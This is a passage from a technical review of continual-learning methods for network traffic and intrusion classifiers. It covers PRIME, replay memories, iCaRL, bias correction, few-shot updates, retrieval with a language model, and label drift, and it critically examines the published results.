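PRIME starts with Learning without Forgetting (LwF). It freezes most of the network, adds an output layer for the new categories, and trains that layer together with the hidden layers just before it. If the loss on the new categories stays high and unstable, PRIME pauses the update and checks the hidden layers.

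This second stage uses two measures. The first is the effective rank of a layer's weight matrix, which estimates how many independent directions the layer really uses. The matrix has a set of singular values, which describe its strength in each direction. If s_i is the share of their total that belongs to direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−[s_1 × ln s_1 + s_2 × ln s_2 + …])

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. PRIME divides the effective rank by n, the number of neurons in the layer.

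The second measure is H / n^α, where H is the entropy of the neurons' activity and α adjusts for the size of the layer. Entropy is higher when activity is more varied. PRIME combines the measures into

P = 0.8 × (effective rank / n) + 0.2 × (H / n^α)

and expands the layer if P exceeds a threshold. To choose suitable values, Qin and colleagues trained networks with different layer sizes on traffic from Android apps. Accuracy stopped improving at 512 neurons. In smaller layers the effective rank was closer to the number of neurons, and they took a ratio above 0.85 as a sign that the layer needed to grow. Together with their value of 0.95 for the activity measure, this implies a threshold of about 0.87.

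The third stage widens the layer with Net2Net, which enlarges a network by copying existing neurons. For example, copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the network's output unchanged. PRIME adds a little random noise to the copies so that they can learn different things. The fourth stage freezes the original weights and trains the added ones with LwF.

### Loss of plasticity

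Qin and colleagues present the check as a test for loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this decline in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on thousands of two-class image problems of equal difficulty. On early problems, the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th problem, they did little better than a model with no hidden layers, and some did worse.

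Forgetting cannot explain this, because each test covered only the problem the network had just learned. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time while continuing to train on all the old images. The network was at first more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Keeping every old flow would therefore protect a traffic classifier from forgetting, but not necessarily from loss of plasticity.

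In these experiments, many neurons became almost inactive and the rest became more alike. Dohare and colleagues fixed this by resetting the least-used neurons, about one in a 512-neuron layer every 200 training steps. They set the reset neurons' outgoing weights to zero so that the resets did not disturb the network's existing outputs. This eliminated the deficit on CIFAR-100.

PRIME's check seems to detect a full layer rather than a loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that the neurons' outputs had a low rank in networks losing plasticity, whereas PRIME expands a layer when the effective rank of its weights is high. A high value suggests that the layer is full, which can happen in a small network that has never been updated. Qin and colleagues also set PRIME's threshold by comparing layers of different sizes, not by following one network through many updates. Adding neurons is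 a sensible response to a full layer, but their experiments are weak evidence about plasticity. Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not appear over only a few tasks.

### What PRIME's results show

Qin and colleagues compared PRIME with LwF, EWC and an unprotected baseline on three datasets. In the first, a classifier for four applications learned three more. The second divided VPN and ordinary traffic into chat, streaming, file transfer and everything else. The third started with ten Android apps and added two per update from a set of 40. The table gives the average accuracy over all batches after the last update.

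| Dataset | Baseline | LwF | EWC | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPTAS-Tbps (4 + 3 applications) | 73.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| ISCX-VPN2016 (four types of traffic) | 59.5% | 58.5% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| MIRAGE19 (10 apps, then 2 per update) | 57.2% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |

PRIME had the highest average every time, while LwF and EWC did worse than no protection on two of the three datasets. But the results varied a lot. On IPTAS-Tbps, PRIME's ten runs spanned about 49 points, far more than its 6-point lead.

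PRIME's advantage came from forgetting less. On MIRAGE19, it lost an average of 25.9 points on earlier apps, compared with 34.9 for EWC and 41.2 for the baseline. It scored lower than the others on forward transfer, the paper's measure of how earlier learning helps with new apps (0.77 against 0.83 to 0.84). This pattern is better explained by PRIME freezing old weights than by it restoring the model's ability to learn.

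The forgetting figures also warrant some caution. With a single update, the paper's formulas imply that average accuracy over the two batches should drop by half the loss on the old batch. On IPTAS-Tbps, PRIME's average accuracy drops by 6.9 points, close to the expected 7.0, but the baseline's drops by only 8.4 points, against an expected 17.2.

Qin and colleagues do not state whether the classifier had to choose among all the apps or only among those in the right batch. The baseline's score of 57.2% on MIRAGE19 suggests the second, easier test. If the experiment used all 40 apps, there were 16 batches, and an unprotected classifier that recognised only the last batch would average about 6%. A classifier that was given the right batch and guessed between its two apps would score 50%. The frozen layers may have preserved some old knowledge, but they are unlikely to account for the 50-point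 gap between 6% and the baseline's score. PRIME's lead over LwF and EWC may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on live traffic, where every app is a possible answer.

Growing the model also adds computation at run time. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that methods that add parameters are difficult to use when decision time is strictly limited. PRIME keeps the added computation low, with only one or two small expansions in its experiments.

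*Malware Traffic Classification via Expandable Class Incremental Learning With Architecture Search* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search algorithm to design the expandable network. It reports accuracies, averaged over all update stages, of 98.55% and 99.09% for two ways of dividing the categories in Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, into updates. The averages include early stages with few categories, so accuracy after the last update could be lower. An expandable network can also train on stored examples, so high accuracy alone does not show that expanding the network makes old traffic unnecessary.

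## How much does keeping a sample of old traffic help?

Replay means keeping a sample of labelled old flows, called the replay memory, and mixing it into the training data for each update. On network traffic, it usually preserves old categories far better than methods that store no old flows. How close it comes to full retraining depends heavily on the dataset. In one experiment, the old applications lost about 10 points of F1 after a single update, while in another they lost almost none after three.

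### How an update with replay works

The operator selects and stores some labelled flows from each old category, called exemplars. When a new category arrives, they add an output for it to the head and train the classifier on batches that contain both new flows and exemplars. Afterwards they select exemplars for the new category too, and discard some older ones if the memory is full.

Training on the exemplars pushes up the scores of old categories, which plain fine-tuning does not do. In the earlier worked example, after eight training steps on a new flow from C, the classifier mislabelled an old flow from A, scoring it 1.97 for A and 2.17 for C. If each step also trains on a stored copy of the old flow, the classifier needs six steps instead of five to label the new flow correctly. After eight steps, the old flow scores 2.56 for A and 1.71 for C, and A's lead grows from then on. This is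 the best case, because the exemplar is identical to the flow being tested.

How much the exemplars help depends partly on their share of each training batch. Suppose an update adds an application with 50,000 flows and the memory holds 1,000 exemplars. If the operator pools them and draws batches of 256 at random, a batch contains about five exemplars. Reserving half of every batch for exemplars raises that to 128, but each exemplar then appears about 50 times for every pass through the new flows. The network may memorise the exemplars instead of learning what flows in each category have in common.

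A memory can also limit the training steps without supplying training examples. Marasco, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAN*, describe a method of this kind called A-GEM. At each step it computes one gradient on the new flows, g, and another on the stored flows, m. If the inner product g · m is negative, a step that helps the new category would hurt the old ones, so A-GEM replaces g with

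g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] × m

For example, if m is (1, 0) and g is (−0.6, 0.8), the correction removes the harmful −0.6 and leaves the rest of the step unchanged, giving (0, 0.8).

### Which flows to keep

The simplest way to choose which old flows to keep is at random. If the old traffic arrives as a stream of unknown length, reservoir sampling draws a random sample without storing the whole stream. The first m flows fill the memory. After that, the nth flow enters with probability m/n and replaces a stored flow picked at random. Each earlier flow was in the memory with probability m/(n − 1) and, if it was there, stays with probability (n − 1)/n, so every flow seen so far has the same probability, m/n, of being in the memory.

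A uniform random sample of the traffic may contain few or no flows from rare categories. If a botnet produces one flow in 10,000, a memory of 1,000 flows will usually contain none of them. Class-balanced reservoir sampling corrects this by giving each category its own share of the memory. Once the memory is full, a new flow from a small category replaces one from the largest category, and the method chooses at random which flows to keep within each category.

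Herding chooses exemplars whose average feature vector is as close as possible to the average of their whole category. It picks them one at a time. If μ is the category's average and f_1 to f_k are the exemplars' feature vectors, the kth choice is the flow that minimises

distance between μ and (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k) / k

Suppose a category has four flows, and a single feature takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, with an average of 4. Herding picks 3 first because it is closest to 4. It then picks 2, which gives an average of 2.5, the closest to 4 that any second pick can get. It picks 10 third because that gives an average of 5, which is closer to 4 than the average of 2 it would get by picking 1. So herding can keep an unusual flow, but only when that flow brings the sample's average closer to the category's average than the other remaining flows would.

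There is little evidence on how much it matters which old traffic samples are kept. *Continuous Select-and-Prune Incremental Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification in Distributed SDN Networks* (Duong, Tran and Tran, 2024) presents CoSP, a system that combines a strategy for selecting samples with pruning, which removes parts of the neural network. CoSP improved on other incremental methods by 1.07% in accuracy after the last update and by 0.94% in forgetting. Even if selection produced all of that gain, it would be small compared with the difference between keeping old samples and keeping none.

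### The arithmetic of a fixed memory

Many systems fix the total size of the memory, so each new category leaves less room for the old ones. With 1,000 exemplars, each of 10 categories gets 100. The table shows the effect of adding more categories. The last column gives the chance that random selection leaves the memory with no example of a kind of flow that makes up 5% of its category, such as an application's logins.

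| Categories | Exemplars per category | Chance of missing a 5% kind of flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 25 | 28% |
| 200 | 5 | 77% |

If a fixed sample of 1,000 old flows is split evenly, each category keeps 100 flows when there are 10 old categories, but only five when there are 200. Five flows can hardly represent an application that produces many kinds of traffic. The imbalance with the new category also gets worse. A new application with 50,000 flows outnumbers each old one by 500 to 1 when there are 10 old categories, and by 10,000 to 1 when there are 200.

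Records of packet sizes, directions and times take so little storage that an operator who is allowed to keep them could usually keep a much larger sample. Training time need not be an obstacle either, since even 100 exemplars for each of 200 categories would come to 20,000 flows, fewer than the new application's 50,000.

### Correcting the head's bias

Replay alone does not remove the head's bias towards new categories, so Wu and colleagues proposed a correction called BiC. After the usual training, BiC freezes the network and adjusts only the new categories' scores:

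corrected score = α × z_k + β

BiC leaves the scores of old categories unchanged. It fits α and β on a small set of examples held back from training, with equal numbers of old and new examples. Suppose an old flow scores 4.0 for its own category and 4.6 for a new one. If α is 0.9 and β is −0.3, the new category's score falls to 0.9 × 4.6 − 0.3 = 3.84, and the classifier labels the flow correctly.

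The correction has only two parameters, so it needs few examples, but these must be taken from the memory. Holding back one exemplar in five does little harm when each category has 100, but when each has five, the single flow held back may not represent its category well.

A nearest-mean classifier avoids the biased head and can compute its class averages from the exemplars. The number of training flows then does not directly affect the decision, though it still affects the backbone.

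### iCaRL on 40 Android apps

iCaRL (Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning), an image-recognition method from 2017, combines several of these ideas. At each update it trains the model with distillation on both the new examples and the exemplars. It then selects exemplars by herding and classifies by nearest mean.

In 2021, Bovenzi and colleagues applied iCaRL to traffic classification, using their small neural network and about 100,000 flows from 40 Android apps. Their modified version, iCaRL+, classifies with a softmax head instead of by nearest mean. It also adds exactly as many outputs as each update needs, whereas the original reserves spare outputs in advance.

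Bovenzi and colleagues based these changes on tests in which softmax beat nearest mean on models trained from scratch. Those tests are weak evidence about updates, because nearest mean is meant to avoid a bias towards recent categories, and a model trained from scratch has no such bias. But iCaRL+ also forgot less than iCaRL after an actual update, especially when the model had already been trained on more than ten apps. Bovenzi and colleagues suspect that their small backbone's features were not robust enough for nearest mean to work well.

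The main experiment started with models trained on 2, 10, 20 or 30 apps and added two more, using a memory of 1,000 exemplars. Each test ran ten times with different apps, with full retraining as the baseline. On average, iCaRL+ scored about 10 F1 points below full retraining on the old apps, and the gap on the new apps was about three times as large. Freezing the backbone preserved performance on the old apps much better, but the model did not learn the new ones properly.

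Surprisingly, the new apps did worse than the old ones, even though they had far more training flows. Bovenzi and colleagues attribute this to a loss that puts too much weight on reproducing the old model's outputs. Their test of memory size supports this explanation. As they increased the memory from 100 exemplars to all the old flows, forgetting decreased but results on the new apps got worse. Storing more old traffic therefore does not guarantee a better update when the method also uses distillation.

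Losses on old apps grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, for up to four consecutive updates. Adding ten apps in one update worked better than adding them in five updates of two. This is awkward for an operator who wants to add each app as soon as it appears, and Bovenzi and colleagues recommend retraining from scratch after a few updates. However, each update took only about a tenth as long as full retraining.

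*Continuous and Adaptive Learning for Network Traffic Analysis* (Cerasuolo, 2025) reports that a newer method, MEMENTO, comes within 2 F1 points of training from scratch after a single update. Many operators would accept that gap, but it could grow over repeated updates, as iCaRL+'s did.

### A nearly perfect result on attack traffic

Results for replay were much more favourable in a 2026 experiment on attacks. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin and colleagues split eight categories from the CICIDS2017 dataset into four steps of two. The first step contained benign traffic and one denial-of-service attack, which floods a server to make it unavailable. The next two steps added three more denial-of-service attacks and password guessing on FTP (file-transfer) servers. The last added Heartbleed, which exploits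 a flaw in encryption software, and password guessing on SSH (remote login) servers.

All the methods used the same network, a transformer that takes 78 features of each flow. The table gives results on all eight categories after the last step. The second column shows how many old flows were available for that step.

| Method | Old flows available | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 0.0052 | 0.0014 |
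| Weight penalties (EWC) | None | 0.0324 | 0.0353 |
| Distillation (LwF) | None | 0.0699 | 0.1231 |
| iCaRL | 2,000 | 0.8770 | 0.5448 |
| Balanced replay, 1% | About 6,800 | 0.9949 | 0.9352 |
| Balanced replay, 5% | About 34,000 | 0.9987 | 0.9283 |
| Balanced replay, 10% | About 68,000 | 0.9994 | 0.9953 |
| Joint model | All | 0.9997 | 0.9979 |

Fine-tuning's accuracy of 0.0052 means that the model forgot every earlier category. The test set has 227,723 flows, of which 1,181 belong to the last two categories: 2 are Heartbleed and 1,179 are SSH password guessing. A model that recognised those two categories perfectly and nothing else would score 1,181 / 227,723, or 0.0052. Weight penalties and distillation did only slightly better than fine-tuning.

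iCaRL's accuracy looks respectable until one notices that 77% of the test flows are benign. A model that labelled everything benign would score 0.766, and iCaRL's macro-F1 of 0.5448 shows that it did badly on some attacks. The comparison with balanced replay is also uneven. At the last step, iCaRL had less than a third as many exemplars as even the 1% memory. It also differs in its use of distillation and nearest mean, so the experiment does not reveal which difference held it back.

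Ariffin and colleagues' "balanced" replay kept the same percentage of each category, so its memory was also unequal across categories. At 1%, it held about 5,200 benign flows but only 33 from the smallest earlier attack category. They also tested a memory that sampled categories in proportion to their frequency, which should have much the same composition. It scored similarly at 1%, with 0.9967 accuracy and 0.9468 macro-F1, and had the same scores as balanced replay at 10%.

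The macro-F1 scores are very sensitive to errors on Heartbleed, which has only two test flows. If a model misses one of them and raises no false alarms, the category's F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and macro-F1 drops by 4 points. Identifying both correctly but raising two false alarms among more than 227,000 flows would have the same effect. This may be why balanced replay's macro-F1 was slightly lower with a 5% memory than with 1%. Each configuration also ran with only one random seed, so how much the scores vary by chance is unknown.

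All of these results come from one dataset, and researchers have found mislabelled flows in it. A further test gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the set-up. Ariffin and colleagues tried three other networks, prepared the data differently and capped the largest categories at 50,000 training flows. Replay with a 10% memory again beat every other incremental method, but its accuracy was between 0.948 and 0.966.

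The way they scaled the features may also have helped. Suppose a classifier divides each flow's duration by the longest seen so far, 60 seconds, so a 30-second flow becomes 0.5. If a later attack includes a 600-second flow and the operator updates the scale, the same 30-second flow becomes 0.05, and the old weights no longer suit it. Marasco and colleagues found that scaling with statistics from the whole dataset consistently worked best, but a deployed classifier can't do this because it would need future traffic. Ariffin and colleagues computed their scale on the training data, apparently including the attacks that arrived in later steps. An operator should store exemplars unscaled, so that old and new flows can share whatever scale the update uses.

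### When benign traffic appears at every step

That first test included benign traffic only in the first step, although a deployed detector receives it all the time. Ariffin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every step included benign flows alongside the new attacks. The table shows the results after the last step.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.7707 | 0.3538 |
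| Weight penalties (EWC) | 0.7702 | 0.3486 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 0.7827 | 0.5832 |
| iCaRL | 0.9469 | 0.7238 |
| Balanced replay, 1% | 0.9980 | 0.9643 |
| Balanced replay, 10% | 0.9989 | 0.9960 |
| Joint model | 0.9955 | 0.9795 |

Fine-tuning's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 77%, but the model had still forgotten five of the seven attacks almost completely, which a security team that watched only accuracy could easily miss. Benign traffic and the last two attacks make up 77.1% of the test flows, so a classifier could reach that accuracy by recognising only those three categories. If it called everything else benign, its macro-F1 would be about 0.36, very close to the 0.3538 that fine-tuning got.

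The second version is closer to real use, and it suggests that fresh benign traffic protects only the benign category, so old attacks need their own examples. An operator can record new benign flows every day but may not see an old attack again for months, so stored attacks are the most valuable part of the memory.

Replay's lead over the joint model here is probably noise. The joint model trains on all the data in both versions, yet it scored 0.9997 in the first and 0.9955 in the second, a difference larger than replay's lead.

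### Why the two studies disagree

Bovenzi and colleagues lost about 10 points on old apps in one update, while Ariffin and colleagues lost almost nothing over three updates. The number of exemplars per category explains less of this difference than it seems to. A memory of 1,000 exemplars spread over 30 apps holds about 33 per app. In the attack experiment, the 1% memory also held 33 exemplars of the smallest earlier attack, yet average forgetting was only 0.2 points of accuracy.

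The main difference is probably how easily the categories separate. The joint model made almost no mistakes on the attacks, so there was little overlap for an update to disturb, and a few exemplars could represent each category. The features also made the attacks easier to identify. They are statistics of the complete flow and appear to include the destination port. FTP and SSH servers normally use ports 21 and 22, so the port alone does much to identify the two password-guessing attacks. Bovenzi and colleagues used only the size, direction and timing of the first 100 packets, and many apps load their content in similar stages.

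The balance of training data was also more favourable than in the Android dataset, at least in the last step. The two final attacks had only 3,545 training flows between them, so even a 1% memory held almost twice as many. In the Android dataset, two average apps have about 3,600 flows, while the memory holds 1,000.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Bovenzi and colleagues report macro-F1. By that measure, balanced replay with a 1% memory was 6 points short of the joint model, but only half a point short in accuracy. An operator with many similar applications should expect results closer to the Android ones, while one who adds a few distinctive attacks may do nearly as well as the attack experiment suggests.

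### More categories, smaller steps

*Advancing Malware Detection in Network Traffic with Self-Paced Class Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared more methods on 20 categories of malware and ordinary applications. One test started with ten categories and added two at a time, and another started with five and added five at a time.

The published scores seem to be averages over all six stages. If each category had the same number of test flows, a model that recognised all of the first ten categories, and then only the latest two after each update, would average 27.4%, close to the 27.5% published for plain fine-tuning. The accuracy after the last update matters more to an operator, and it can be worked out from the averages.

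| Method | Average, two at a time | Average, five at a time | Implied final, two at a time | Implied final, five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.5% | 51.4% | 9% | 24% |
| Weight penalties (EWC) | 28.3% | 52.0% | 9% | 25% |
| Distillation (LwF) | 29.4% | 61.7% | 6% | 37% |
| BiC | 51.5% | 89.8% | 15% | 73% |
| iCaRL | 88.7% | 95.9% | 87% | 91% |
| SPCIL | 89.6% | 97.2% | 88% | 96% |

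SPCIL, Xu and colleagues' own method, adds a new feature extractor at each update, freezes the old ones and also trains on stored flows. It was barely better than iCaRL when categories arrived two at a time. Their "upper bound" is SPCIL without the part that shrinks the network, and they did not include a joint model.

iCaRL did far better here than in the other two studies, even with its nearest-mean classifier. The network had 11 million parameters, against about 200,000 in the Android experiment, which fits Bovenzi and colleagues' suspicion that their backbone was too small. BiC's collapse with small steps is harder to explain. It had to fit a new correction at each of five updates instead of three, and errors in the corrections may have built up.

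Bias correction can work well in other conditions. *Explainable federated class incremental learning for Encrypted Network Traffic classification* (Carillo, Cerasuolo and colleagues, 2025) covers updates in which several networks train a shared model without pooling their traffic. A variant of BiC did best with two networks (F1 of 82%), and iCaRL+ did best with ten (79%). The best way to correct the head therefore seems to depend on the setting, so an operator would have to test the methods on their own traffic.

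### Updates with five to ten flows

A new attack may have only a few labelled flows. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Di Monda, Montieri and colleagues (2024) tested updates with five to ten flows for each new attack and the same number for each old category. The two datasets had nine and seven old categories, and each gained three new attacks that flood a target with traffic.

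Rethinking Few-Shot, the method that did best overall, first trains the network, then trains a second copy to match both the correct labels and the first copy's outputs. After that the backbone stays frozen. To add an attack, the system stores the feature vectors of that attack's flows. It labels each incoming flow by its nearest stored neighbour. No weights change, so an update takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 620 seconds for full retraining.

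With ten flows per category on the first dataset, the few-shot method reached an F1 of 95% over all 12 categories, compared with 92% for full retraining. On the second dataset, it reached 90% with five flows per category, compared with 88% for full retraining. These scores don't show that the method learns more from a few flows than full retraining does from the whole dataset, because the two were tested differently. Di Monda and colleagues tested the few-shot method on five flows from every category at a time, and the retrained model on 30% of the dataset, with its natural imbalance.

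This difference can change F1 a lot. Suppose a classifier recognises every flow of a rare attack but also gives that label to 1% of the flows in a common category. If the test contains equal numbers of both, 99% of the flows labelled as the attack are attacks, but if it contains 100 attack flows and 30,000 common ones, only 25% are. Full retraining was about 5 points better on overall accuracy, though that comparison also used the two different tests.

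False alarms would be the main problem in deployment. On the first dataset, the few-shot system labelled 9% of benign flows as attacks, mostly as two of the three newly added attack types. At that rate, a network with a million benign flows a day would produce 90,000 false alarms a day. The experiment also included only one update. After three updates, Stein and colleagues' packet classifier, which also had a frozen backbone and five examples per new category, was right only about 60% of the time.

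A sample of old traffic does not help if the update cannot use it properly. In one of the methods that did poorly, Di Monda and colleagues trained only the new outputs, on both old and new flows, and froze everything else. On the second dataset, F1 on the old categories was between 30% and 40%. The old outputs were frozen, so they could not adjust to the new ones even though the training data contained old flows.

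### Searching a database of labelled flows

A system can also use its stored traffic directly each time it classifies a flow. *MalRAG* does this with a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-32B, whose weights never change. It stores each labelled flow's payload bytes, packet lengths and packet timing in a database. For every suspicious flow, it takes these steps:

1. Restrict the search to stored flows that use the same protocol.
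2. Find the five closest flows by payload, the five closest by packet length and the five closest by timing.
3. Discard any match that is too far away, using a limit based on the usual distances within that match's category.
4. Give the language model the flow, the remaining matches and their labels, and ask it to choose a known category or "novel".

Adding a category would mean adding its flows to the database and its name to the list of possible answers. Because this involves no training, it does not cause catastrophic forgetting, but flows from an old category can still be assigned to the new one if the two overlap. The paper presents easy extension as an advantage but does not test it by adding categories in steps.

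The system identified known categories well, with macro-F1 between 93% and 99% on three datasets. Nearly all of this ability came from the database. On the dataset with 20 categories, removing the database search lowered F1 from 99% to 2%, which is worse than guessing. The language model still has to interpret the matches correctly, and some smaller models did this badly. On one dataset, replacing Qwen3-32B with ChatGLM4-9B lowered F1 from 94% to 47%.

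This approach does not reduce the need to keep old traffic. The database held 80% of the labelled flows, far more than the 1% to 10% kept in the replay memories. Running a model with 32 billion parameters on every flow would be too slow for most networks, so *MalRAG* examines only flows that another detector has already flagged. The experiments did not include a simple vote among the retrieved flows, which would need much less computation, so it is unclear how much the language model adds.

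## What happens when the labels themselves change?

In one form of label drift, an operator discovers that some flows labelled as web browsing came from a botnet and has to correct the labels, even though the flows have not changed. Until then, the training data, the replay memory and the test set all contain the wrong labels. Preventing forgetting does not help, because it also preserves what the classifier learned from the old labels.

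### Several changes with one name

In the simplest case, an expert relabels individual flows but the definitions of the categories stay the same. For example, if a security company identifies a server as a botnet's control point, an expert may change the label of earlier flows to that server from "browsing" to "botnet".

An operator can also change the category definitions. They might split video into live and recorded, merge two kinds of password guessing, or decide that a port scan must reach 50 ports instead of 10. The old labels were correct under the old definitions, but some do not fit the new ones.

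Experts can change too. A tired expert makes scattered mistakes, whereas an expert who changes criteria consistently labels the same kind of traffic differently from before. In Garcia and Valeros's port scan, an expert might at first count the operating system's resent packets as part of the attack, and later label them as normal behaviour.

"Label drift" can also mean a change in how common each category is. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way, though it also discusses drifting annotators under that heading. Traffic can change like this within days, as in the CICIDS2017 dataset, where attacks became much more common.

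No flow's correct label changes in that case, so relabelling would not help. If the traffic within each category still looks the same, the operator can adjust the classifier's probabilities instead. They multiply each one by

new share of the category / old share of the category

and then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. Suppose a classifier learned from traffic with 2% attacks and gives a flow a 20% probability of being an attack. If attacks now make up 40% of traffic, "attack" gets 0.20 × 40/2 = 4.00 and "benign" gets 0.80 × 60/98 = 0.49. The corrected probability of an attack is 4.00 / 4.49, or 89%.

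### How often verdicts change

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels change, though for Android apps rather than network traffic. Their labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They labelled an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded those flagged by one to three. They then compared the recorded VirusTotal results with newer ones.

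Of 369,906 apps originally labelled as malware, 2,985 (0.8%) now count as benign. The reversals were very uneven across the years.

| Year of app | Originally malware | Now benign | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44,383 | 24 | 0.05% |
| 2014 | 45,756 | 345 | 0.75% |
| 2016 | 45,134 | 177 | 0.39% |
| 2017 | 21,359 | 1,108 | 5.19% |
| 2018 | 39,350 | 1,242 | 3.16% |
| 2019–2022 | 165,215 | 74 | 0.04% |
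| 2023–2025 | 8,709 | 15 | 0.17% |

Apps from 2017 and 2018 make up 16% of the malware but 79% of the reversals. Age does not explain this, because the labels from 2013 have had the most time to change, yet hardly any have.

The 0.8% figure covers only changes from malware to benign. For an intrusion detector, a change from benign to malware is more dangerous, because the detector would keep letting the attack through. The figure may also miss apps that lost many detections without reaching zero. The number of engines flagging an app fell by more than half for 24% of the 2017 apps, and some of those apps may now be below the threshold of four. Still, in nine of the twelve years more apps gained detections than lost them, so the original verdict usually gained support.

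These rates may not apply to network traffic. Antivirus companies can scan the same app again years later, but a network operator may have kept only a summary of an old flow. An operator who never rechecks old labels will also find no revisions, however many labels are wrong.

A new definition can change far more labels than revised verdicts do. Raising the malware threshold from four engines to five would remove the label from 12% of the malware in LAMDA, and raising it to ten would remove it from 58%. Haque and colleagues tested whether the threshold matters by building ten datasets, one for each exact number of engines, from 4 to 13, that had flagged the malware. Average performance differed little between the datasets, and Haque and colleagues conclude that the threshold has minimal impact. But they trained and tested each detector under a single definition, so this result doesn't cover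 an update that mixes labels from two definitions.

Labels are revised too rarely to explain most of the decline in a detector's performance over time. One detector, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, had an F1 of 97% on other apps from those years, 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47% on later ones. Haque and colleagues attribute such declines mainly to changes in the apps.

### Are revised items the uncertain ones?

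If a classifier were less certain about items with outdated labels, an operator could use its confidence to decide which labels to recheck. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested this on Android apps. For each year, they trained a classifier on 70% of the apps whose labels had not changed. They then measured the entropy of its predictions on the remaining 30% and on the apps with revised labels. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives both answers the same probability.

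In the early years, the classifier was less certain about apps with revised labels. When it used features such as the permissions an app requests, its mean entropy for 2016 was 0.479 for these apps and 0.340 for the others. The gap had almost disappeared for apps from 2023 to 2025, but few of those had revised labels, so the later estimates are less reliable.

Even the early gap might not save an expert much work. Suppose 0.8% of stored labels are wrong, and the classifier is uncertain about half of the items with wrong labels and 30% of the rest. Rechecking only the uncertain items would raise the share of wrong labels among those checked from 0.8% to 1.3%.

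### Experts whose reliability drifts

An expert's accuracy can fall within a single working session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper also reports that, in a public dataset of image labels, nine annotators' accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks.

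Mou and colleagues built a system that either labels each item itself or sends it to the expert. It learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and takes account of whether their recent answers were right. With simulated experts based on three real annotators, this raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a system that ignored time. With the annotators' real answers replayed, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. The system also did better on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts.

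Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system still gained 0.9 to 3.0 points on the images.

This approach would only partly help with traffic. A classifier can take over from a tired expert on categories it already knows, but not on unfamiliar applications, where the operator needs an expert most. For those, it would make more sense to postpone the work or ask someone else. The method also assumes that the correct answer to each item stays the same, so it does not address changes in the labelling criteria.

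Checking an expert's accuracy normally requires items with known answers. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, estimate it instead from how often labellers agree. Their method requires at least three labellers who choose between two labels. It assumes that they make mistakes independently and are right more than half the time. If p_i is the accuracy of labeller i, then

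C_ij = (2p_i − 1) × (2p_j − 1)

where C_ij is the share of items on which labellers i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose three experts have C_12 = 0.48, C_13 = 0.32 and C_23 = 0.24. Then (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes the first expert's accuracy 90%. If C_12 later falls to 0.24 and C_13 to 0.16 while C_23 stays the same, the first expert's accuracy has fallen to 70%.

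Using more past labels makes this estimate less noisy, but labels from before a change make it out of date. The method therefore sets how far back to go by comparing estimates from periods of different lengths. In tests on synthetic data, images and video, it maintained high accuracy more consistently than methods that always used a period of the same length.

Measuring agreement cannot detect a change that all the experts make at the same time. If all three start labelling resent packets as normal, they will agree as often as before, but their new labels will follow a different rule from their old ones. The assumption that experts make independent mistakes would also fail if they all relied on the same misleading server name.

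### Corrections to a traffic dataset

Researchers have repeatedly corrected CICIDS2017, the attack dataset on which balanced replay scored almost perfectly. Its errors were there from the start, but correcting a label affects a trained classifier in the same way as revising a verdict. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists user-reported faults, including duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems.

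One early correction rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original traffic traces and significantly improved the results of machine-learning models. That 20% includes traces that needed rebuilding, so it is not the share of wrong labels. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022), Lanvin and colleagues reported several flaws in the labels and the packet capture. They note that practitioners often treat labels as correct and rarely verify them. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), their work showed that such errors substantially change reported detection performance.

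Better labels may not account for all of the improvement. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Rosay and colleagues (2022) extracted the flows again from the raw packets with new software, which improved the results of every algorithm they tested.

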